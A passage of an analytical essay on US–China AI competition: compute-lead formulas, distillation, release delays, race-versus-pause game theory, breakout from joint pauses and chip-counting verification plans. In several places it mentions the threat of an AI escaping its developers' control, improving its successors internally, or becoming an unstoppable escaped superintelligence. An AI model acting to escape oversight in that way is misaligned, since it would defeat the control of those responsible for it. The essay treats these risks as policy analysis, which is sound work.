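
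3.25 × log₂(*R*).

A fourfold advantage in computing power therefore gives a lead of six and a half months. At this rate, a country that doubled its computing power while its rival's stayed the same would gain only about three months.

China also depends heavily on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of its computing power by the end of 2027. Some are bought legally and some are smuggled, but Chinese companies get the most computing power by renting American chips in other countries. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on rented chips there and fly home with it.

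The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). On 19 November 2026 it extended them by requiring a licence for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its foreign computing power.

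If the new rule halved the computing power of Chinese companies, the expected American lead would grow from 13 months to a little over 16, according to the formula. How long the larger lead would last depends on Chinese chips. Alibaba says it is training its next models on its own chips, and Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with the chip designer Huawei. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

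### How drafting closes half the gap

If computing power alone should put China 13 months behind, the main reason it is only about seven months behind is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer asks the stronger model millions of questions, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them.

Distillation has become more valuable as companies have shifted towards reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its successes. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on these techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that trains on a leading model's finished answers gets much of the skill without having to run the failed attempts itself. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American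 AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with its models in three months. Moonshot, one of the six, attributes the gains in Kimi K3 to its own changes to the model's design. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has copied an ability, others can distil it from that developer's model without using an American model.

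The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about six and a half of the 13 months, as much as having four times as many chips would. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. There is little evidence for these figures, but it includes what DeepSeek published about its distillation experiments.

Followers gain in other ways too, so ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. A follower can buy specialised training data months later for a fraction of the price. It can read about techniques that already work, hear about others from researchers at parties in San Francisco, or steal them. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than six and a half months.

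Some analysts instead credit Chinese engineering for the small gap, because companies with few chips have to use them well. DeepSeek has made real advances in efficiency, but ChinaTalk doubts that engineering explains the gap, since American companies can run many more experiments and also adopt Chinese advances. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

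Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would stop using distillation, because copying could keep it close to the frontier but could hardly take it past. He acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. One company's experience proves little, but it is what one would expect if distillation were worth several months of progress.

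American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data, and OpenAI says its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. The Business Times reports that Zhipu's next flagship model is late partly because of such safeguards. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. Even if a company hides how its model reasons about a programming task, it still has to give customers the code, which distillers can collect.

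### When the follower would draw level

The simplest calculation leaves drafting out. Count progress in months of the leader's normal speed, and suppose the leader is *L* months ahead when it slows to a fraction *s* of that speed. The follower keeps advancing by one month's worth of progress every month. After *t* months the leader has reached *L* + *st* and the follower has reached *t*, so they are level when

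*t* = *L* / (1 − *s*).

If the leader is seven months ahead and slows to half speed, the follower catches up after 14 months. In that time the leader makes seven months of progress instead of 14, so it delays its own AI by seven months, the size of its lead. The same holds at any reduced speed *s*, because the follower catches up at the time *t* when the delay, (1 − *s*) × *t*, equals the lead, *L*. Amodei's limit is therefore correct if the follower's speed never changes.

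| Leader's speed | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 9 months | Lead of 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 35 months | 45 months | 65 months |
| 50 per cent | 14 months | 18 months | 26 months |
| Full pause | 7 months | 9 months | 13 months |

A follower that relies on the leader's advances will slow down when the leader does. Hindustan Times compares Chinese companies to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison overstates their dependence, because they also have their own chips and researchers. They could still reach any level of AI, but later.

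Suppose that without drafting China would be 13 months behind, and that drafting always closes half the distance between what China could do alone and the American frontier. China is then six and a half months behind at the start. After *t* months of American slowdown, the gap is

(13 − (1 − *s*) × *t*) / 2.

At half speed, a three-month lead remains after 14 months, when the simple calculation put it at zero, and China catches up only after 26 months. The first formula should therefore use the 13-month lead that computing power would give, not the seven-month lead that tests show. China can get closer to the frontier by copying, but to pass it, China must be able to reach it without copying.

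If American companies prevented drafting altogether, the lead would grow to 13 months, and China would again need 26 months to draw level. Stopping distillation would keep the United States further ahead in the meantime, but in this model it would not by itself delay when China catches up.

The model probably overstates slightly how long the leader would stay ahead. China keeps whatever it has copied, and can use a copied AI to speed up its own research. Two years is also long enough for Chinese chips to improve. A long American slowdown might persuade more companies to build up their own research, as ByteDance did. Under a full pause, the American lead would still be gone in about 13 months. The fourth premise holds for a long or complete stop, but a moderate slowdown could last about two years before China caught up.

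### Limiting inputs and delaying releases

A government could slow AI companies by limiting their computing power, and the formula for computing power suggests that this would shorten the lead by less than one might expect. If American companies could use only half their chips for frontier AI, their computing advantage over China would fall from 16 times to eight, and the lead from computing power alone would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If drafting still halved the gap, China would be about five months behind. If the companies could use only a quarter of their chips, China would still be about three months behind.

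These losses happen once. After the cut, the companies' computing power could grow at its old rate, and so could their AI. A cap that never rose would shrink the lead far more, because China's computing power would keep growing towards it. The conversion into months is also based on years when people did nearly all the research. If AI now does much of it, and that AI runs on the same chips, a cut could shorten the lead by more months than past trends suggest. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

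If AI accounts for 80 per cent of Anthropic's twofold speed-up, as METR estimates, a limit on automated research that removed AI's help would slow Anthropic to about 60 per cent of its present speed. If every American company slowed that much and China did not, a seven-month lead would last 17 or 18 months, and a 13-month lead would last almost three years.

Nobody prominent in the industry is proposing to go that far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

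The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled what these delays would achieve. Lifland (2026) reports the median results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. They are very uncertain and assume that the waiting period applies to every improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
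| 60 to 90 days' wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland's group expects that delaying one large training run by six weeks would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research would continue. All these delays are shorter than the American lead, so none would hand the lead to China.

Lifland, however, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any lead over China allows, and so would probably require an international agreement. Even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than a seven-month lead, so it is out of reach unless the lead grows or China slows as well. With the 13-month lead that computing power would give, a one-year slowdown becomes possible, but it would use up nearly all of the lead.

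The other approach is to let companies build at full speed but make them wait longer before releasing new models, so there is more time for safety testing. ChinaTalk reasons that if drafting off American models is worth about six months to China, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six, Chinese companies lose about six months of new material to learn from. The gap between the best public models might hardly change.

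Even if drafting closes only half the distance, a six-month delay in releasing American models would leave Chinese companies about nine and a half months behind the real frontier, up from six and a half, because they could distil only models that were six months old. But the gap between the best released American model and the best Chinese one would shrink to about three and a half months. Newspapers would probably report that China was catching up, and companies could use those reports to demand an end to the delay.

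Delaying releases also does nothing about the danger that worries Amodei most, because an AI can improve its successors or escape its developers' control inside a company long before any customer uses it. Other ways of drafting, such as spying, would continue too, since they don't depend on a release. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue under either kind of slowdown, though not all of it would go to Chinese companies. A country could also combine the two, limiting inputs to slow its own companies while delaying releases to slow their followers.

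### Safety rules and chip sales

Scott Alexander argued in 2025 that the safety laws then under discussion were far too cheap to erase the United States' lead. The laws would have made the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone hack infrastructure or build biological weapons. In Astral Codex Ten he guessed that the testing might cost a company $25 million, while training a future model might cost $25 billion or more. People in the industry told him that delays and complexity would raise the total to about 1 per cent of training costs, and he added another 1 per cent for the next round of laws.

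Alexander calculated that an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large under the rules. At three and a quarter months per doubling, the delay is about three days. If the rules cost 10 per cent, the delay would be about two weeks.

Chip sales could matter far more. Alexander cited an estimate that selling China advanced American chips freely would cut the American advantage in computing power from 10–30 times to about two times. A fall from ten to two would shorten the lead by seven and a half months, roughly the whole lead that Epoch measures. Yet some of the loudest opponents of safety rules favoured the sales. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts", but he also worked to loosen the restrictions on Nvidia, the largest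 maker of AI chips. Nvidia argues that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. It may be sincere, but Chinese companies could use American chips while learning to make their own.

Alexander doubted that safety rules would slow the United States relative to China at all. Rules that make companies secure their data centres also keep out Chinese spies, and devices that report a chip's location would make chips harder to smuggle.

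His figures are right for the laws he was discussing, but a rule that stopped companies from using AI in AI research would set them back by much more than 2 per cent. He accepted that China might solve its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s, and that fears of losing the lead would be reasonable if stronger rules were in force by then. If he is right about the date, a slowdown now would reduce the lead less than one ten years from now.

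### How large a lead would be enough

Better measurements might not settle the matter, because opponents of a slowdown have not said what lead would satisfy them. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", to leave room for pacing. Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, argues that the obstacle is psychological, and that people who fear losing to China will always find some field where it seems to be winning.

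When Chinese models trail on tests, people cite other advantages, such as China's electricity supply and the return of Chinese researchers. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that it has too few advanced chips to turn the extra power into useful computing. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Neither advantage is likely to change who leads during a slowdown of a few months. Qian's diagnosis that people turn to these other advantages explains why a seven-month lead can feel like no lead, though it may be too dismissive of China's strength in factories and robots.

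A government that wanted to slow down by a definite amount would have to choose the smallest lead it could accept. If the lead is nine months and the government wants to keep at least three, it can delay its own AI by six. If it raises the minimum every time the lead grows, it will never slow down, however well its chip controls work.

Widening the lead to make a slowdown safe could also give China a reason to attack first. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

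## When a joint slowdown holds

The United States could not safely slow down alone for much longer than its lead allows, so a slowdown of several years would need China to slow down too. According to the fifth premise, the two countries cannot arrange this, because no agreement would reliably restrain either of them. Whether that is true depends on how much a country would gain by cheating, how likely the other side is to catch it, and how much time the other side would have to respond.

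### Racing or pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice as a game between two countries, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses. A country that pauses puts safety first and moves more slowly, though it may still get there before its rival. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it has built. The researchers chose that figure after looking at surveys of AI experts.

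A country scores 1 if it wins and keeps control of its AI. If its rival wins and keeps control, the country scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *W* runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both countries score −*C*, so a larger *C* means that losing control is worse. When *W* and *C* are both 1, the drop from winning to domination by the rival is as large as the drop from domination to loss of control.

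The model also includes the gap in capability between the countries and a variable, σ, that measures uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. The smaller σ is, the more likely the faster country is to win. If one country races while an equally capable rival pauses, the racer wins 82 per cent of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68 per cent when it is 0.2.

The formulas in the model give these average scores for one of two equally capable countries when σ is 0.1.

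| What the countries do | Loser gets nothing (*W* = 1), *C* = 1 | Loser gets nothing (*W* = 1), *C* = 5 | Loser gets half (*W* = 0.5), *C* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | 0.41 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | 0.49 |

When the loser gets nothing and *C* is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and score 0.28, though each would have scored 0.50 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that opponents of a joint slowdown usually have in mind.

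When *C* rises to 5, a country whose rival pauses does far better by pausing too, because winning a race isn't worth the risk. But if the rival races, racing is still slightly less bad than pausing. This is a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to do whatever the other does and both would rather pause together than race. The same dilemma arises if *C* stays at 1 but the loser keeps half of the prize.

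The history of conquest is evidence about *W*. If a modest technological gap tends to bring lasting dominance, as the usual story about British India suggests, *W* is close to 1 and only a great fear of losing control can sustain a pause. If a gap more often brings trade concessions and unequal treaties, as Britain's did in China, *W* is smaller and a pause is easier to sustain.

### What makes a pause stable

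Let *q* be the chance that a country would lose if both countries behaved alike, which is one half for equals. When the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice if

*C* > (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *q* − 1.

When the rival races, pausing is still the better choice if

*C* > (0.85 × *W* / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × *q* − 1.

For two equal countries, this gives the following thresholds.

| Winner's advantage | Doubt (σ) | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
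|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds, and so does moderate doubt about superintelligence. A country gains less from sprinting if it can't be sure of reaching superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues call the region below the lower threshold a world of preemption, where both countries race. Between the thresholds, the outcome depends on trust. Above the higher one, both countries pause even without trust.

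In this model, when rivals are unequal, the country that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose one country is so far ahead that it would win 88 per cent of the time if both behaved alike, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. Once *C* passes about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it expects to win anyway and has little to gain from risk. The follower joins the pause only when *C* passes about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

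The researchers also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a pause more likely. They cite opinion polls, open letters signed by AI scientists, and the safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023. This evidence shows that scientists and voters are worried and that governments were willing to fund research, but it is much weaker evidence that a president would consider losing control several times worse than losing to China.

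The model is also very simple. Each country makes a single choice, the race ends when one of them wins, and neither can promise to pause and then cheat.

### When the prize is also the danger

*W* and *C* may not be independent. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted for the sake of argument that the first country with superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, as supporters of an American race believe. They then argued, for three reasons, that this belief makes racing a terrible idea.

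One risk of racing is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack first. The United States could try to avoid this by keeping its project secret, but such a large project would be very hard to hide. If spies can get in, the rival may copy the work and keep pace.

Another is loss of control. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of every great power would be just as hard to defeat if it escaped its makers' control. The very rapid improvement needed to put one country that far ahead would also leave little time to learn how to control the AI.

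The last is the concentration of power at home. The few people in charge of such an AI would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, even in a country that had raced to build the AI to protect its democracy.

In the payoff table, a large *W* usually comes with a large *C*. Someone who uses the conquest of India to show how much a superior power can take should also expect an escaped superintelligence to be nearly unstoppable. They can still favour racing if they think an escape is very unlikely. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely an escape is in general. They argue only that it is more likely if their opponents are right about the military advantage.

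They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In their example, each country scores 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A country that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p* expects 10*p* from cooperating and 1 + *p* from defecting, so it should cooperate whenever *p* is above one in nine. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give each country enough confidence to cooperate.

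That result depends heavily on the scores. By the same calculation, using the model of Roussel and colleagues for two equally matched countries with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, a country must be 20 per cent sure of its rival if *C* is 5, but 79 per cent sure if *C* is 2. Governments that fear losing control only a little more than they fear each other would therefore need very good inspectors.

### How long an agreement can last

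Breakout means leaving an agreed slowdown, secretly or openly, to gain a lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies secret breakout from a joint pause. In Gan's scenario, the leader and the follower both stop improving their AI but continue their safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. Then the follower secretly starts improving its AI again.

The follower in Gan's example is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because about 81 per cent of its progress at first comes from drafting. Those 12 months are the leader's time to respond. If the leader takes *D* months to detect the breakout and another *ℓ* months to get its own programme running again, it stays ahead only if

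*D* + *ℓ* < catch-up time.

A lead is useful to a country that wants an agreement because it gives that country time to notice if the other side cheats. Even a lead much too small to let its holder dominate anyone can provide most of a year of warning.

The warning time shrinks during the pause, though, because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that cheats later has more chips to cheat with. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, even though the visible gap stays the same. If inspectors need ten months to find a breakout, they would detect a follower that cheats on the first day two months before it catches up, but they would be more than a month too late if it cheats after a year.

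Gan also works out when monitoring is worth its price. The example gives each country 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other cheats. If the leader catches the follower in time, it restarts its own programme and the follower gets only the 1.0 of an open race. With a chance *x* of being caught in time, a cheat expects

3.2 − 2.2*x*.

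The expected payoff from cheating equals the 2.5 from complying when *x* is about 32 per cent, so inspectors who catch a third of cheats in time would be enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

To have a 32 per cent chance of finding a breakout within a window of *w* months, inspectors must work at an average detection rate of about 0.383/*w* per month, and each country pays 27 times that rate for the monitoring. At the start, when *w* is 12, monitoring costs each country about 0.86 and leaves it 1.64, which is better than the 1.0 from racing. After two years *w* is 5.7, and monitoring would cost 1.80 and leave only 0.70, so both countries would rather race. Monitoring and racing leave each country equally well off when the window is 6.9 months long, in month 18.9.

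| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worth starting |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |

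Gan chose the scores and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, and the reasoning behind them is more useful. A low monitoring cost matters a great deal, and countries with similar computing power need more monitoring. Chip controls could therefore make a later agreement easier to keep, if China is still willing to sign one. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15.

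In the example, a country that cheats anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time, so deterrence works only on governments whose calculations roughly match the model's. The follower also has to worry about the leader cheating, and Gan simply assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

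The threat to restart also has to be believable. Gan takes some numbers from an AI Futures Project scenario in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and calculates an 80 per cent chance if both countries race. At that level of risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, and the rival could work that out in advance. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of shared safety research have made a race less deadly.

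The main benefit of an agreement in this model is extra time. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, and a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29 per cent. The leader can't safely pause alone for longer than that, but a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to finish can make the other's AI safe as well. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent.

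### Counting chips

Most proposals for detecting cheating rely on tracking chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that the computing power behind large AI projects is easier to detect, restrict and count than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes. Chips that report their own location would come later.

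The most detailed plan for a joint slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI improve under joint limits, and pause in 2035, when it is about as capable as the best human experts. They use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe, then resume development in 2040. Without a deal, the group expected superintelligence in 2030.

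Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the plan would work between governments that don't trust each other. Both would send inspectors to the few companies that design and make advanced chips, so that new chips go only to licensed buyers. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the size and electricity use of large data centres. Nearly all the chips would end up in data centres that both sides can audit. The group behind the plan thinks the countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way.

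The plan is also meant to make breakout pointless. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, rivals could hold switches that disable each other's newest data centres. They could also build those data centres in third countries, such as Mongolia for American ones and Canada for Chinese ones. If the deal collapsed, either side could then destroy the other's machines with less danger of starting a world war. The initial monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, according to the summary.

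A stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers doubt that anyone will learn to control superintelligence in time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, sets out a draft treaty. It would stop progress, potentially for decades, well before AI matched top human experts.

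The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². The upper limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Governments would look for hidden chips through supply records, electricity use, surprise inspections, spies and whistleblowers.

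RAND asks for much less. It advises funding verification technology now to keep options open. That advice is easy to defend whatever one thinks of the treaties, because Alexander expects data-centre monitoring equipment to take a year or two to develop, and a government that decided to negotiate in a crisis would not have that long.

### Secret projects

The obvious worry is that inspectors will miss some chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort to hide chips, starting a year before the deal, could secure between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. The group thinks a project that small would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, though its members disagree about this and remain very uncertain.

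If the estimate is right, it also weakens Gan's clock, which runs because a cheat's computing power keeps growing. A hidden project could grow very little if inspectors watched every chip factory. But the clock still matters if a country throws the inspectors out and uses its declared data centres. The forecaster Tom Davidson made a related criticism of Plan A, which allows a huge stock of chips to build up during the deal. He called the stock "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn those chips to AI research if the rules broke down. The switches and the foreign data centres are meant to prevent that.

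Better algorithms are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 10²² FLOP would be enough to train a model that takes 10²⁴ today. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary computers.

The draft treaty would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and have governments interview the researchers with the skills to do it, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people. Plan A would instead keep most research public so that no company could hide a dangerous discovery. It would slow the search for better algorithms and let AI improve mainly through more chips, because a hidden project can use published ideas but not somebody else's data centre.

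A commenter on the announcement of Plan A asked what would happen if both governments learned of an algorithm so efficient that either could build superintelligence on hidden chips. Each could then cheat secretly, so the agreement would hold only if both feared superintelligence too much to build it. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues, *C* would have to be above the higher threshold. Ordinary inspection can support a pause only while building superintelligence still takes many chips.

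Inspections can also reveal military secrets, a risk that Gan's model leaves out. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who blame this risk for the rarity of arms control. Inspectors need to see enough to be sure of compliance without learning how to win a war. Katzke and Futerman think this rules out a treaty covering all military AI, but that superintelligence projects would be easier to inspect because they would need enormous data centres that could be kept separate from everyday uses of AI. Their case for easier inspection is less convincing now than it was in 2024, because AI now does much of the work of improving AI and can do it on the same kinds of chips that answer customers' questions.

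In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Dave Friedman objects that even Plan A's inspections would take a lot of trust. Each side would have to trust, among other things, the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. This is a good objection to calling the deal "trustless", as Alexander does. It is a weaker objection to the deal itself, since an agreement needs only enough trust to make cheating a bad bet.

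### Giving up the lead

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would end the United States' technological lead. Alexander thinks China might sign Plan A partly for this reason, since a country that is behind should welcome a tie.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues show why the leader might prefer racing to a joint pause. Suppose *W* is 1 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time. If both countries race, the leader scores about 0.75 − 0.15*C*. If both pause and its lead stays the same, it scores 0.88, which beats racing for any *C*. If the pause ends in a tie, it scores 0.50, which beats racing only if *C* is above about 1.7. The follower scores 0.12 from a pause that preserves the gap and 0.50 from a tie. So the leader should welcome a pause that freezes its lead, while the follower has a strong reason to ask for one that closes the gap.

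The two governments could strike a bargain between those positions if both are afraid enough of losing control. If they aren't, no inspection system will produce an agreement, because the leader would have to give up too much. Anyone defending Plan A to Americans therefore has to argue that the lead is worth less, or the race is more dangerous, than it seems. Both arguments are reasonable, since the measured lead is only about seven months and would be very difficult to turn into dominance.

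Equal access to AI would not keep the countries equal for long, either. In Alexander's example, advanced AI helps the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of American to Chinese output is about nine times what it was at the start. Plan A would handle this by limiting AI-assisted growth to special zones that both countries monitor, but adding these zones would make an already ambitious agreement much harder to negotiate.

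### Whether governments would agree

Plan A assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, which its critics find easy to mock. Kokotajlo's group says this is meant to show what good decisions would look like, and tries to make everyone else in the scenario behave realistically. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with small steps that build confidence, as past arms control did.

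Friedman's more serious point is that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep the rule when its leaders or its relative power change. Alexander accepts that agreements decay. The treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two. The draft treaty might have to last longer, which makes it more vulnerable to this decay.

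These precedents count against a permanent ban more than against a slowdown of a few years. The fifth premise is that no agreement can hold reliably, but two extra years of safety research do not require a fifty-year agreement. Gan's example suggests that even a two-year slowdown would require cheap monitoring, a follower that is clearly behind, and governments that want to avoid a race.

### After the September summit

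American and Chinese officials are talking about AI, but they have not agreed to slow its development. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

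Xi said that both countries should make sure AI stays under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. But afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than most measurements suggest, and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

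An incident channel could help if an AI escaped its developers or if one government mistook an accident for an attack. It could also be a first step of the kind Scher and colleagues recommend. But it doesn't limit training runs or let anyone count chips. Every serious proposal for a joint slowdown requires the United States to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, and Trump says a country in the lead should not do that.
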